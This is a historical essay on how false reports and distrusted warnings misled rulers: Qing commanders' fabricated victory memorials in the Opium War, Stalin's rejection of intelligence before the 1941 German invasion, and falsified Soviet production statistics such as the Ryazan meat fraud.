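In 1839 the Daoguang emperor sent Lin Zexu to Canton (Guangzhou) to stop the opium trade. Lin confiscated more than 20,000 chests of opium from foreign merchants, and Britain sent a fleet, which arrived in June 1840. The fleet sailed north to alarm Beijing, then returned to Canton, where the British first negotiated and then fought. From August 1841 they captured a series of ports along the coast, and the Treaty of Nanjing ended the war on 29 August 1842. The emperor followed the war from Beijing through secret reports called palace memorials. One that left Canton on 4 June 1841 reached him on 18 June, so a commander there could expect to wait about a month for an answer.

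In *The Qing Empire and the Opium War*, first published in Chinese in 1995, the historian Mao Haijian compared these reports with other records. Platt (2018), in *Mao Haijian. The Qing Empire and the Opium War*, calls the book a bombshell in its time. One reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *False accounting sparks war of words*, was Mao's argument that Qing officials persistently and deliberately sent false reports and that the British version of the fighting was much more reliable.

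The British accounts also have faults. *鸦片战争参战英军的“远征”叙事及其影响* (Tu, 2026), a study of British officers' memoirs, finds that the officers played down the violence and refused to call the conflict an opium war. But they had less reason to misreport who held a fort after a battle, or how much silver they had received.

False reports began before the fleet arrived. On 3 November 1839, two British warships fought a group of Chinese junks at Chuanbi, near Canton. The British blew up one junk and sank or badly damaged several others, killing at least 15 men. One British sailor was wounded. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, Lin's report gave no hint of a defeat, and the emperor believed the Chinese had won a great victory.

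### Yishan at Canton

In 1841 the emperor gave Yishan, a member of the imperial clan, the title General-in-Chief of Repressing Rebellion and sent him to Canton to destroy the British. Yishan attacked their ships with fire rafts on the night of 21 May. *Attack on Canton*, a set of documents that an English-language journal printed in June 1841, includes the account of Charles Elliot, the British representative. He reported that the British destroyed more than 100 armed boats and fire vessels and then took the fortified heights above the city in eight hours.

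On 27 May the city's authorities agreed to pay six million dollars within a week, with the first million due before sunset. If they paid late, the total would rise to seven million, then eight, then nine. Yishan, his two fellow commissioners and all the troops from other provinces had to withdraw more than 60 miles from the city.

Yishan had written to the emperor the day before, when white flags were already flying over Canton. His memorial listed only victories, as Mao shows in a passage from his book introduced by Lawson, one of its translators, in *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China* (2018). Yishan claimed to have sunk a steamship and burned a three-masted warship, and the emperor wrote "very good" and "heartening" on the memorial. At the end, Yishan cursed Chinese traitors who were helping the enemy, which gave him an excuse to use later.

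By 4 June, General Yishan had to explain why the British had held the forts above the city. He now wrote that they had come to the walls to deliver a petition. In his account, their chief pointed to the heavens and to his heart. A Chinese officer shouted that the general would never receive them, since his only orders were to fight. The foreigners then took off their hats, threw down their weapons and bowed. They wanted only to trade again and to collect the money that Canton's licensed merchants owed them. Yishan thus presented the ransom as a repayment of debts, part of which the authorities had advanced on the merchants' behalf.

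Foreigners in Macao and elsewhere on the coast could soon read much of what Yishan was telling the emperor and compare it with the actual terms. *Memorial from Yihshan and his colleagues to the emperor*, dated 3 June, was in print in English translation by July. In it the commissioners assure the emperor that Canton "happily has escaped without (much) damage". The June documents in *Attack on Canton* also include a second report attributed to Yishan, which may not be genuine. In that report, weeping townspeople beg him to make peace and the foreigners ask for one million taels of silver. The real ransom was worth more than four million taels.

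The emperor believed the story. He replied that the foreigners had the character of dogs and goats and were not worth haggling with, and he allowed trade and the payment of the debts. Mao points out that the emperor had earlier refused to reopen trade when another general, Yang Fang, reported that this was all peace required. Because Yishan had described the foreigners as bowing, the emperor could grant as a favour what he would not concede to an enemy. In that respect, the lie may have led to a more sensible decision than the truth had.

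It also persuaded him that the war was over. On 28 July, anxious about the expense, he ordered the withdrawal of the reinforcements he had sent to the coast. But the British government had rejected the terms Elliot negotiated in January and had sent Henry Pottinger to replace him and continue the war. In August the British took the port of Amoy (Xiamen), and by the end of October they also held Dinghai, Zhenhai and Ningbo. Yishan could not have reported London's decision, but if he had reported honestly that the British had left Canton with six million dollars and an undefeated fleet, the emperor would have had reason enough to keep the troops where they were.

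### Why officials lied and others let them

According to Lawson, the court knew so little about British weapons that it blamed each defeat on a cowardly or incompetent commander, and negligence could carry the death penalty. Commanders therefore hid their defeats, so the court continued to learn little about British weapons.

Qishan's fate showed them that candour could be dangerous. He had replaced Lin at Canton in late 1840. He understood that the Qing forces could not match the British, so he negotiated and offered terms that included Hong Kong. The emperor had him arrested, confiscated his property and later sentenced him to death. Lin, whom Mao judged to have been honest about the most important things, was sentenced to exile in Ili, in the far north-west, while Yishan received a commendation and many gifts.

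These punishments did not last. *鴉片戰爭的和戰人物品藻與士人網絡* (Tang, 2016), a study of how scholars' networks made heroes and villains of the war's leading officials, reports that Qishan soon went free and was governor-general of Sichuan by 1846. But an official deciding what to write in May 1841 knew that Qishan was a prisoner and had lost his estate, and couldn't have known that he would return to office.

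Yishan's colleagues at Canton could have exposed him in their own secret memorials, but had good reasons not to. The terms of 27 May required the seals of the commissioners, the governor-general, the garrison commander and the provincial governor, so nearly everyone with the standing to expose the ransom shared responsibility for it. Yishan then recommended 554 officers, soldiers and militiamen for promotions and honours. Mao observes that most of the officials in Canton had some connection with these men, and all of them now had a stake in Yishan's story.

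The provincial governor, Yiliang, was willing to denounce people. Chinese Text Project's *怡良* records that early in 1841 he alone reported Qishan to the throne for giving away Hong Kong. He then signed Yang Fang's request to let merchants from India trade, and the emperor stripped him of his rank but left him in his post. Yiliang had learned that he could safely accuse a negotiator but not recommend concessions. He would also have had to explain his own part in the ransom if he accused Yishan.

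### Yijing at Ningbo

The emperor appointed another imperial clansman, Yijing, to recover the cities lost in October. The plan was to attack Dinghai, Zhenhai and Ningbo on the same day. Bei Qingqiao, a poet on Yijing's staff, recalled that shortly before the attack Yijing had his staff compete to write the announcement of victory, and ranked the entries himself.

Chinese troops attacked on 10 March 1842. At Ningbo, the British let them into the city and then fired on them in the narrow streets. Fandom's *Battle of Ningpo*, which is not a strong source, gives figures of 5,000 Chinese troops, 500 to 600 of them killed, and five British wounded. The attack on Zhenhai also failed, and the one on the island town of Dinghai did not take place that day.

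Bei blamed the troops waiting offshore at Daishan, who he said were too frightened to sail. Qiu and Qiu (2024), in *鸦片战争浙东海上反击战考实*, compared his account with British military records and found that the British had learned of the plan and raided Daishan several times. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Chinese being taken prisoner at Taishan, 8 March 1842* describes one such raid, in which boats from the steamer Nemesis burned several junks two days before the attack. So even a critic on Yijing's own staff got an important fact wrong and judged the soldiers unfairly.

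The sea attack finally took place on 14 April. Yijing reported it as a victory, and the emperor rewarded him. The attack did not recover Dinghai, but Qiu and Qiu believe it upset British plans to attack Hangzhou, so the report may not have been pure invention. Xu Shidong, a Ningbo gentleman, wrote about townspeople who captured or killed British soldiers on their own initiative. Zou (2023), in *一則「海氛」紀事的輯印史*, reads his emphasis on their initiative as a quiet complaint that Yijing was doing so little.

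The emperor punished Yishan and Yijing for their false reports only after the war was lost and the treaty had made the reports impossible to believe. He condemned both men to death in late 1842, but neither was executed, and both later held office again.

### The Taiwan shipwrecks

Two British ships ran aground on Taiwan during the war, the transport Nerbudda in September 1841 and the brig Ann in March 1842. Pottinger later described what happened, relying on survivors' accounts. The officers and British soldiers on the Nerbudda left in the boats, abandoning 240 Indian sailors and camp followers. After five days these men came ashore on rafts. Some drowned, people plundering the wreck killed others, and the authorities imprisoned the rest. The 57 people on the Ann surrendered without firing a musket.

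Dahonga, the military commander on Taiwan, and Yao Ying, the senior civil official, reported that they had beaten off attacks. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, one of their reports listed five "white", five "red" and 22 "black" foreigners killed, and 133 "black" foreigners captured. On 14 May 1842 the emperor made Dahonga a Grand Guardian of the Heir Apparent, according to Chinese Text Project's *達洪阿*. Because he believed the captives had come to invade the island, the emperor also ordered the execution of all but their leaders. Officials beheaded most of them that August, the month the two governments made peace. Eleven captives were still alive when the British asked for them back. Pottinger put the number of dead from both ships, from all causes, at 283.

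The British corrected the false reports in November 1842, when Pottinger issued proclamations about the Taiwan prisoners in Chinese and English and demanded that the emperor punish the officials who had deceived him. They had tried this before. houghton.hk's *China 1840-1842*, a digest of newspapers from the period, includes a proclamation in Chinese from June 1840 in which they accused Lin and his colleague Deng Tingzhen of reporting falsely to the emperor.

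The emperor at first answered that rewards and punishments were his own affair. But in January 1843, fearing a new quarrel, he ordered Yiliang, who by then governed Fujian and Zhejiang, to investigate. Yiliang reported that the victories were false. The emperor was furious, cancelled most of the rewards and had both men brought to Beijing for trial. They spent twelve days in prison before he released them in October, and in December he gave Dahonga a new post.

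Many educated Chinese thought the two men were innocent, and some later writers have agreed. More than thirty officials came out to greet Yao when he reached the capital. Yao's defenders had some grounds for suspicion, since Pottinger was an enemy with a grievance and Yiliang had been told to settle a diplomatic problem. But Tang finds that nearly everything they wrote about the battles came from Yao himself, who told the story repeatedly in letters and at dinners. In one letter Yao denied inventing anything, but he also wrote that, after so many defeats elsewhere, he had hoped good news from Taiwan would lower the enemy's morale and console the country.

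### What the court knew about Britain

In the spring of 1842, after more than two years of fighting Britain, the emperor told officials to ask the prisoners how large the country was, whether it bordered Russia, and whether a land route led from it to the Muslim cities in the far west of his empire. He also wondered how a twenty-two-year-old woman had come to rule it, and whether she had a husband. Bernard's *Narrative of the Voyages and Services of the Nemesis* (1844) remarks on the strange questions that mandarins asked the captives in Taiwan.

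The questions were reasonable, since the emperor had to guess where the British might attack next, but they came late, and other people could have answered them. Canton's licensed merchants had dealt with the British for generations. Lin had employed translators there to work through foreign newspapers and a geography of the world. In the summer of 1841, on his way into exile, he met his friend Wei Yuan at Zhenjiang and asked him to write a book about foreign countries, which became the *Illustrated Treatise on the Maritime Kingdoms*. Lin, now in disgrace, and Wei, a private scholar, had much of the information that the emperor's officials were seeking from shipwrecked sailors.

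*Lin Zexu's "Moral Advice to Queen Victoria"* describes what Lin had learned about Britain as limited and even mistaken. In September 1839 he told the emperor that British soldiers would be useless on land, partly because their tight leg wrappings made it hard to bend. On the eve of the war he wrote confidently that the British would not attack. These were errors in gathering information, made by an energetic official who was trying to find out the truth. Even if every later memorial had been honest, the emperor would still have started with a badly wrong idea of the enemy.

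### Whether honest reports would have changed anything

A possible objection to Mao is that the lies hardly mattered because the Qing would have lost anyway. The military part of this objection is hard to dispute, since honest reports to the emperor could not have given the Qing steamships or better guns. When the British took the island forts of North Wangtong, below Canton, they found 167 guns and about 2,000 defenders. They took 1,300 prisoners and, according to a despatch in The Gazette, suffered no casualties.

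Accurate reports might have changed the emperor's orders. If he had known how the fighting at Canton had gone, he would have had less reason to send thousands of men into Ningbo the following March. If he had known that the Taiwan captives were castaways, he might not have had them killed. An earlier peace was also possible. After the British stormed Zhenjiang in July 1842, their admiral wrote in another despatch in The Gazette that he would go on to Nanjing unless the Chinese government made acceptable overtures. The emperor could have made such overtures months earlier, though he would have had to accept much harsher terms than Qishan had discussed.

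Some evidence suggests that frankness could move the emperor. After the defeat at Ningbo, Liu Yunke, the governor of Zhejiang, sent him a list of ten reasons for alarm, and the emperor soon turned to the officials who eventually negotiated the peace. But Qishan had also been fairly frank a year earlier, and the emperor had arrested him. The difference may be that by 1842 there had been too many defeats to blame on individuals, whereas earlier, when other commanders were still reporting victories, an honest one looked worse at his job.

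The false reports probably did their most lasting harm after the war. Scholars who believed that Lin had frightened the British away from Canton, and that Yao had beaten them on Taiwan, concluded that China had lost because traitors at court dismissed its best men. That left little reason to study British ships and guns. Tang notes that by 1845 Beijing was celebrating the empress dowager's seventieth birthday as if in a time of untroubled peace. A new emperor, who came to the throne in 1850, dismissed the chief minister Mujangga (Mu Zhang'a), who had favoured peace with Britain. One of the charges was that Mujangga had framed the two loyal officials from Taiwan.

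In August 1860, during the Second Opium War, British and French troops were advancing on Beijing. Yin's *密探·谣言·报刊* describes how Weng Xincun, a former grand secretary, complained in his diary that he could see couriers and carriages hurrying past but could not find out what the court intended. The official gazette carried nothing about the invasion, while the English weekly in Shanghai reported the capture of the forts guarding the way to the capital.

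## Stalin and the warnings of a German attack in 1941

Joseph Stalin was much better informed in 1941 than the Daoguang emperor had been a century earlier, but the German invasion still caught the Red Army unprepared. Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, which Germany broke in the early hours of 22 June 1941 by launching the invasion, Operation Barbarossa. German forces encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

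Steury's (2006) review of *What Stalin Knew*, a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings of a German attack that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. They came through many channels. Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Missed Chance"), lists at least five Soviet bodies that gathered intelligence. The two that matter most here are military intelligence, which Filipp Golikov ran from July 1940, and the foreign branch of state security, which Pavel Fitin ran under the commissar Vsevolod Merkulov. A spy in Berlin had little reason to invent a German invasion, unlike the Soviet managers who falsified economic reports to cover up their own failures.

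### What the warnings said

Hitler signed the plan for Barbarossa on 18 December 1940. It called for defeating the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over, and for completing preparations by 15 May 1941. On 29 December the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March. Moscow asked for a clearer account, and on 4 January the attaché's source insisted that his information came from a secret order and not from rumour, though he had not seen the order himself. He now said that war would come in the spring and that the Germans expected to defeat Britain first. Meltyukhov calls the report a great success for Soviet intelligence, but points out that it was wrong about the date and about Germany planning to defeat Britain first.

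Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo, was a Nazi Party member, a confidant of the German ambassador Eugen Ott, and a Soviet military spy. In 1940, intelligence officers in Moscow marked one of his warnings as "doubtful material" but indicated that it should still go to Stalin, according to Intel Today's *Richard Sorge, the Spy Who Changed the World, Is Arrested in Tokyo* (2025). In May 1941, after envoys from Berlin briefed Ott, Sorge reported that 150 German divisions were ready to attack. On 30 May he added that the invasion would begin in the second half of June and that Ott was 95% certain of war.

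*Undecided Decision* (Shimizu) credits Sorge with the correct start date of the attack, but the telegrams quoted in *Richard Sorge* (Oleson, 2024) are less precise. Oleson also mentions that Sorge's radio operator, Max Clausen, had lost his enthusiasm for the work and was cutting the reports before he sent them. Some of what Sorge knew may therefore never have left Tokyo.

On 17 April a Soviet intelligence officer in Prague also predicted an attack in the second half of June. His information came from a senior German officer posing as chief engineer at the Skoda works, according to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*.

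On 18 April Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador, gave the Soviet government a memorandum suggesting that, if the war dragged on, some people in Britain might be tempted to end it on German terms, leaving Hitler free to expand eastwards. The next day Cripps passed on a letter from Winston Churchill to Stalin. It said that Germany had begun moving three of its five armoured divisions in Romania to southern Poland, and had stopped only when a coup in Belgrade upset its plans for Yugoslavia. Gavrilov, in *On the Eve of Nazi Invasion*, thinks the timing of the two messages made them look like a provocation.

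In June the British gave Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, more details of German troop concentrations. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, some of these details came from decoded Enigma messages, but Maisky did not know that.

Soviet border troops could see much of the build-up. German reconnaissance aircraft flew deep into Soviet territory more than 200 times, and one that had to land was carrying photographic equipment. Soviet observers also reported that the Germans were collecting river-crossing equipment and that officers' families were leaving the border zone. By 1 June, military intelligence counted 120 to 122 German divisions in the east. On 20 June, an agent in Sofia named 21 or 22 June as the likely date of the attack, according to the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a list of archival documents.

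### Merkulov's report of 17 June

The warning that angered Stalin most came from Berlin on 16 June. Soviet intelligence had two agents there, code-named Starshina, in the Air Ministry, and Corsican, in the Economics Ministry. Their telegram reported that Germany had finished its military preparations and that "you can expect a strike at any time". Merkulov forwarded it to Stalin on 17 June. Stalin wrote back that Merkulov could send his "source" in the German air force to his whore of a mother, since the man was "not a source but a disinformer".

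Fitin described a meeting that day in a memoir he wrote in 1970 (Fitin 2015, *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*). He recalled that Stalin kept him and Merkulov standing and asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that the source was a well-informed German who shared their political views and that there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go." Fitin and Merkulov anxiously telegraphed Berlin to check the report, but Germany attacked before they had an answer.

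Fitin remembered the telegram as naming 22 June, but the text quoted in a note to his memoir gives no date, so he may have added it in hindsight. The same note says that Stalin demanded verification, which makes him seem a little more open-minded than his written reply does. But according to Gavrilov, when another report named 22 June, Stalin called it an English provocation on 21 June and ordered his officials to find and punish its author.

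### Golikov's assessment of March 1941

By then Stalin had been reading for months that such warnings were probably false. On 20 March Golikov sent him a survey of possible German plans. In one of them, three army groups would attack towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev from about 20 May. Apart from the date, this is roughly what happened. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He dismissed talk of war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

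Golikov gave Stalin the evidence and a reason to ignore it. In other cases, Steury writes, Golikov suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's preconceptions. According to a review on HistoryNet, Murphy also found false reports from Soviet military intelligence posts in eastern Europe.

It is hard to tell whether Golikov believed his own conclusion. Meltyukhov defends him, arguing that his material was contradictory and included reports of talks between Britain and Germany. But Golikov also had reason to be afraid. Stalin's police had already shot four former heads of military intelligence: Jan Berzin and Semyon Uritsky in 1938, Semyon Gendin in 1939 and Alexander Orlov in 1940. Golikov's immediate predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and lost the job in July 1940. His dismissal was enough to warn Golikov, although Proskurov was not shot until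 October 1941, after the March assessment.

The purges had damaged Fitin's service too. In 1938 and 1939 Moscow recalled almost all of the service's station chiefs and arrested or killed many of them. Fitin joined in October 1938, after a six-month course, and was running the service by May 1939.

### Stalin as his own analyst

Stalin preferred to read agents' reports himself and draw his own conclusions. Fitin sent the most important ones directly to Stalin, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Marshal Kliment Voroshilov. Sending them directly kept intermediate officials from softening bad news, as the secret palace memorials did for the Qing emperors.

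Nobody had the job of comparing the five services' reports. An analyst who saw them all could have tracked which agents had been right before and noticed when a telegram from Sofia supported one from Berlin. Meltyukhov blames weak analysis in Moscow for letting so much German disinformation reach the Kremlin. A stronger staff would have helped only if its members could safely disagree with Stalin, and Golikov's report suggests that they could not.

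### Noise and deception

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, clues to what an enemy will do, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. She argued that signals are much easier to pick out after an attack than before it.

Stalin's agents predicted that Germany would attack in March 1941, then in the spring, then around 20 May, and later on several dates in June. Each time a date passed without an attack, the next warning looked weaker. Some of the failed predictions may have been accurate when the agents made them, since Hitler postponed the attack. Other predictions were right by accident. According to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, the German naval attaché in Moscow reported on 24 April that the British ambassador was predicting war on 22 June. Hitler did not settle on that date until 30 April.

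Counts such as Steury's 87 warnings can also mislead, because nobody has published a count of the reports that pointed the other way. Meltyukhov complains that editors of the Soviet documents mostly chose reports that later events confirmed. He has his own thesis to defend, that Stalin was planning to attack Germany, but his complaint seems fair whether or not that thesis is right.

The Germans also deliberately spread false explanations for their troops in the east. Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, describes a "smorgasbord of disinformation". In one version, Hitler had not decided whom to attack. In others, Britain was the next target, and the eastern build-up was a feint, a guard for Germany's rear or a way to force concessions from Moscow. Murphy reprints two letters, possibly not genuine, in which Hitler tells Stalin that he is moving troops out of range of British bombers and gives his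 word of honour that he will not attack.

These stories worked because the Germans did not have to hide their army. Once Stalin believed that the troops were there to put pressure on him, he could only take reports of more troops as signs of more pressure. In *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), the political scientist Barton Whaley argued that German deception worked less by confusing Stalin than by making him wrongly confident that Hitler would present an ultimatum before attacking. Gavrilov finds the ultimatum story even in reports from Starshina and Corsican, so Stalin's best agents in Berlin helped spread it.

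Soviet intelligence made the bluff more believable by overestimating German strength in the west. On 1 June it estimated that Germany had 122 to 126 divisions facing Britain, about as many as in the east. The true number in western Europe was less than half that. The estimate made it look to Stalin as if only about half the German army faced him, when most of it did.

### Why better reports did not help

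A reader who distrusts a source can receive an accurate warning from it and hardly change his mind. Suppose Stalin thought there was a 10% chance that Germany would attack that summer, and that the source would send a warning 90% of the time if an attack was coming. But because he suspected that the British or the Germans controlled the source, he thought it would send the same warning 60% of the time if no attack was coming. The warning would then raise his estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to only about 14%.

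In 1,000 such situations, Germany would attack in 100, and the source would give warning in 90 of them. It would also give 540 false warnings in the other 900. Only 90 of the 630 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise Stalin's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to about 14%.

Better access for the spy would make almost no difference. If he never missed a real attack, his warning would raise Stalin's estimate of the probability of an attack to 16% instead of 14%. But if Stalin thought the spy gave false alarms only 10% of the time, a warning would raise the estimate to 50%, even with the spy's original access. Stalin needed a reason to trust the spy, and a more detailed report of the German plan could not give him one, because a competent deceiver would include details too.

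Even with a false-alarm rate of 60%, six independent warnings would still have raised Stalin's belief in an attack to 56%. But if he thought a single British plot lay behind all six, they would count as one warning and leave him at 14%. Steury describes this state of mind, in which Stalin took any ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation of a conspiracy.

British secrecy made it harder to change Stalin's mind. Britain gave Maisky the intelligence without revealing that it came from decrypted Enigma messages. It had good reason to protect that secret, but knowing the source might have made the warning credible. Without it, the warning looked like one more claim from a government that wanted the Soviet Union in the war.

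### Miscalculation or stubbornness

Even a 14% chance of losing much of an army would normally justify putting it on alert. Stalin refused to do so because he thought an alert might provoke the attack. When commanders in Ukraine moved troops into forward positions, Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, told them to pull the troops back and demanded to know who had ordered the move.

The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky thinks Stalin's judgment was wrong but carefully reasoned. On this view, Stalin was using the peace with Germany to rebuild the army, and he placed troops on the frontier as a show of strength. He expected Hitler to avoid a second front while Britain was still fighting, and to make demands before attacking. He also had grounds to distrust the British, who were losing badly in the Balkans and the Middle East and had much to gain from a war between Germany and the Soviet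 Union. In May, Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain to propose peace, and the British government's silence about him made Stalin more suspicious.

These grounds for doubt were reasonable in April but less so by mid-June. Germany had attacked Yugoslavia on 6 April without an ultimatum, and Soviet intelligence was now reporting that the Germans would finish deploying by 15 June and could strike without making any demands. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS published a statement, reprinted as *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (1941), which said that Germany was keeping to the pact and that rumours of an attack had no basis. Berlin did not reply. Stalin kept waiting for an ultimatum, although only the invasion itself could prove to him that none was coming.

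Murphy puts more weight on Stalin's stubbornness and the fear he inspired. Steury agrees that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that the responsibility was "his and his alone". This is too generous to Golikov, though Stalin had appointed him and made it dangerous to report honestly. Stalin's abusive notes of 17 and 21 June are the strongest evidence for Murphy's view, because in them he threatened or insulted sources he had no good way of checking. Gorodetsky's account seems better for the spring, and Murphy's for the final week.

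Stalin did take some precautions. From late April he was moving forces west from Siberia and the Far East, and on the afternoon of 21 June he ordered Moscow's anti-aircraft defences to 75% readiness. Meltyukhov sees the wider build-up as preparation for a Soviet offensive, perhaps in July. Myakota and Kudryashov (2025), in *Советские планы ответа на военные приготовления Германии*, reply that the military plans of that spring were working drafts and that there was no plan to attack Germany. Even if Meltyukhov were right, Stalin would still have had good reason to find out whether Germany would attack first.

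The order to prepare for an attack reached the armies of the western border district at about 2.30 a.m. on 22 June, less than two hours before the invasion. Many units needed three to nine hours to reach their positions. According to Mallinson (2021), Stalin at first insisted that German generals must be acting without Hitler's approval.

An earlier alert would have saved many troops and aircraft, but it would not have corrected Stalin's mistake about where the main attack would come. He had told his planners in October 1940 to expect it in Ukraine, and intelligence reports did not change that expectation. The Soviet command concluded only on the fifth day of the war that the main attack was further north, through Belarus. Believing the warnings would not have been enough to correct this mistake, because they did not clearly show where the main attack would come.

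Stalin seems to have taken Sorge more seriously after the invasion. On 12 July Sorge reported that Japan would join the war only if the Red Army was defeated. Stalin and three senior colleagues initialed the archive copy, which Oleson takes as a sign that they had begun to trust Sorge, though the initials prove only that they saw the telegram. Sorge's later reports that Japan would move south may have encouraged Stalin to send troops from the Far East to fight the Germans. Oleson cites the historian Nigel Askey, who counts only 14 divisions whose transfer those reports could have influenced.

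## Falsified Soviet statistics and the Ryazan meat fraud

The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, set economic priorities. Planners turned these into production targets for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and building sites. Reports on output went back up the same chain. A manager's pay and career depended mostly on reported output as a percentage of the target. A factory director who missed the target by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary.

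The number planners used to judge how the economy was doing therefore also determined who got paid. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law. Managers who fell short of the plan could add fictional output to their reports. These additions, called *pripiski* from a Russian verb meaning "to add on", were a crime because the plan had the force of law.

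Managers who lied were usually careful not to claim too much. In 16 cases where investigators recorded the figure, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. A bigger claim might have earned a bigger bonus, but planners would then have raised the next target.

### Why buyers and superiors joined in

Suppose a steel mill has a quota of 100 tons, delivers 70 and reports 100. The state purchaser is 30 tons short and may miss its own target, so it has good reason to complain. Harrison (2016) uses this example to explain why managers who committed *pripiski* (plan fraud) had to bring their victims into the fraud. A mill could promise to make up the missing steel next month, or hint that an uncooperative customer would get worse service.

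In the countryside, buyers and sellers could both meet their targets with food that was never delivered. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, in western Ukraine, gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, which the farms were to "store" until spring. The procurement office paid the farms 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 1.4 million rubles. The farms had fulfilled the plan but lost 720,000 rubles, the office had made its normal margin, and the industrial workers the potatoes were meant for did not get them.

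Local party leaders covered for managers because they took credit for the same figures. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported meeting its August target, which it didn't reach until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44% short of that month's target. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. The minister then awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. The workers knew it hadn't earned the prize and grumbled, which is probably how the fraud came out.

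### The trials and the party's files

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) draws these cases from the archives of the courts and of the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. In July 1946 a secret decree condemned pripiski as a "criminal, anti-state practice" and ordered the courts to stop being lenient. The courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. By the end of January 1947 they had convicted 242 of 249 defendants, and they sentenced four people to death. The campaign then faded. It was tiny by Soviet standards, since in 1948 alone the courts jailed more than 300,000 people for stealing state property.

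The control commission's files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 complaints of plan fraud, and investigators found 88 of them justified. Where the files record the size of the fraud, it averaged 22% of the plan. Yet four out of five cases ended in a reprimand, a transfer or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Harrison found no connection between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

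Harrison suggests several reasons for this leniency toward managers who lied. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors often could not tell whether a manager had lied to enrich himself or to get an impossible job done. Punishing a lie about an unrealistic plan also raised the question of who had set the plan. Harrison argues that some lies were useful, because a farm could have met an absurd meat target honestly only by slaughtering animals it needed for the following year.

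Eighty-eight cases in twenty years is very few for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, and most of those cases involved large frauds. Harrison estimates how many are missing using surveys of scientists, in which about 2% admit to fabricating data and 34% to lesser misconduct. If small frauds were likewise 17 times as common as large ones, a third of large frauds came to light, and only one in twenty recorded cases was small, then the files include about one small fraud in a thousand. This is a rough guess, since Soviet managers may not have lied in the same proportions as scientists. But émigrés who had worked in Soviet enterprises also described small falsifications as routine and large ones as rare and dangerous.

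Harrison also found fewer medium-sized conspiracies in the records than he expected. He infers that these were the best at avoiding detection, because they included enough people to keep the story consistent but not so many that someone was likely to talk. That is plausible, but it depends on knowing the sizes of all conspiracies, including those never detected.

### Equal cheating

Some statistics can still be accurate when lying is widespread. In 1956 the British economist Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. If managers exaggerate output by the same proportion every year, the reported growth rate is correct even though the reported output is too high. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 105 and managers add 10% in both years. They report 110 and then 115.5, which is still growth of 5%.

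The economists Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield objected that managers would probably lie more when the plan was more ambitious. If true output grows 5% a year and managers overstate it by 10% in the first year and 15% in the second, reported growth in the second year is 9.8%. If they go back to overstating it by 10% in the third year, reported growth falls to 0.4%. A return to more honest reporting would look like an economic crisis, so officials would have a good reason to delay it.

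Archival evidence supports Grossman and Shenfield. The number of cases in the party's files peaked during the war, in the last full year of Stalin's rule and in 1960. More policing could also produce these peaks, but it should bring in smaller offences that investigators had previously ignored, lowering the average size of a fraud. The average fraud was in fact larger in years with more cases. Harrison concludes that pripiski probably did not bias growth rates much over decades, but could badly distort the figures for particular years.

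### Three years' meat in one

The 1960 peak followed a campaign by Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to match American meat production. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what happened in Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow. The region's first secretary, Aleksei Larionov, was an ally of Khrushchev. Ryazan had reported tripling its milk yields in five years, so Khrushchev thought it could do the same with meat. But officials had falsified the milk figures too, so the meat target was less realistic than it looked.

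On 30 December 1958 the regional party pledged 75,000 tons of meat for 1959, about 50 percent more than the year before. Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later a senior official arrived from Moscow and asked, apparently on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000 tons, three times the annual plan. Larionov agreed, and *Pravda* soon printed the pledge on its front page.

By October Ryazan clearly did not have enough cattle. Larionov called in the district party secretaries and asked them one by one whether they would fulfil the plan. His closest allies said yes first and the others followed. According to one of the secretaries, nobody asked how they would do it. Larionov's "meat commission" then telephoned districts before dawn to demand more meat, and officials took animals from farms and private households.

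They made up the rest in three ways:

- Agents bought 39,500 tons in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow's shops, for 237 million rubles. This was legal but added nothing to the country's supply.
- Farms counted 31,200 tons of thin cattle that they had weighed but kept for fattening. The rules allowed this within limits, but officials counted some of the animals twice and invented others.
- Officials recorded at least 16,800 tons in "non-goods transactions". Cooperatives sold meat back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again, with false receipts for meat that did not exist.

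On 16 December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had produced 150,000 tons of meat. Subtracting these three amounts leaves 62,500 tons, close to the 60,000 that Gorlizki gives as the true figure. Larionov had meanwhile promised 200,000 tons for 1960. Chinese officials were inflating their grain harvests in the same years.

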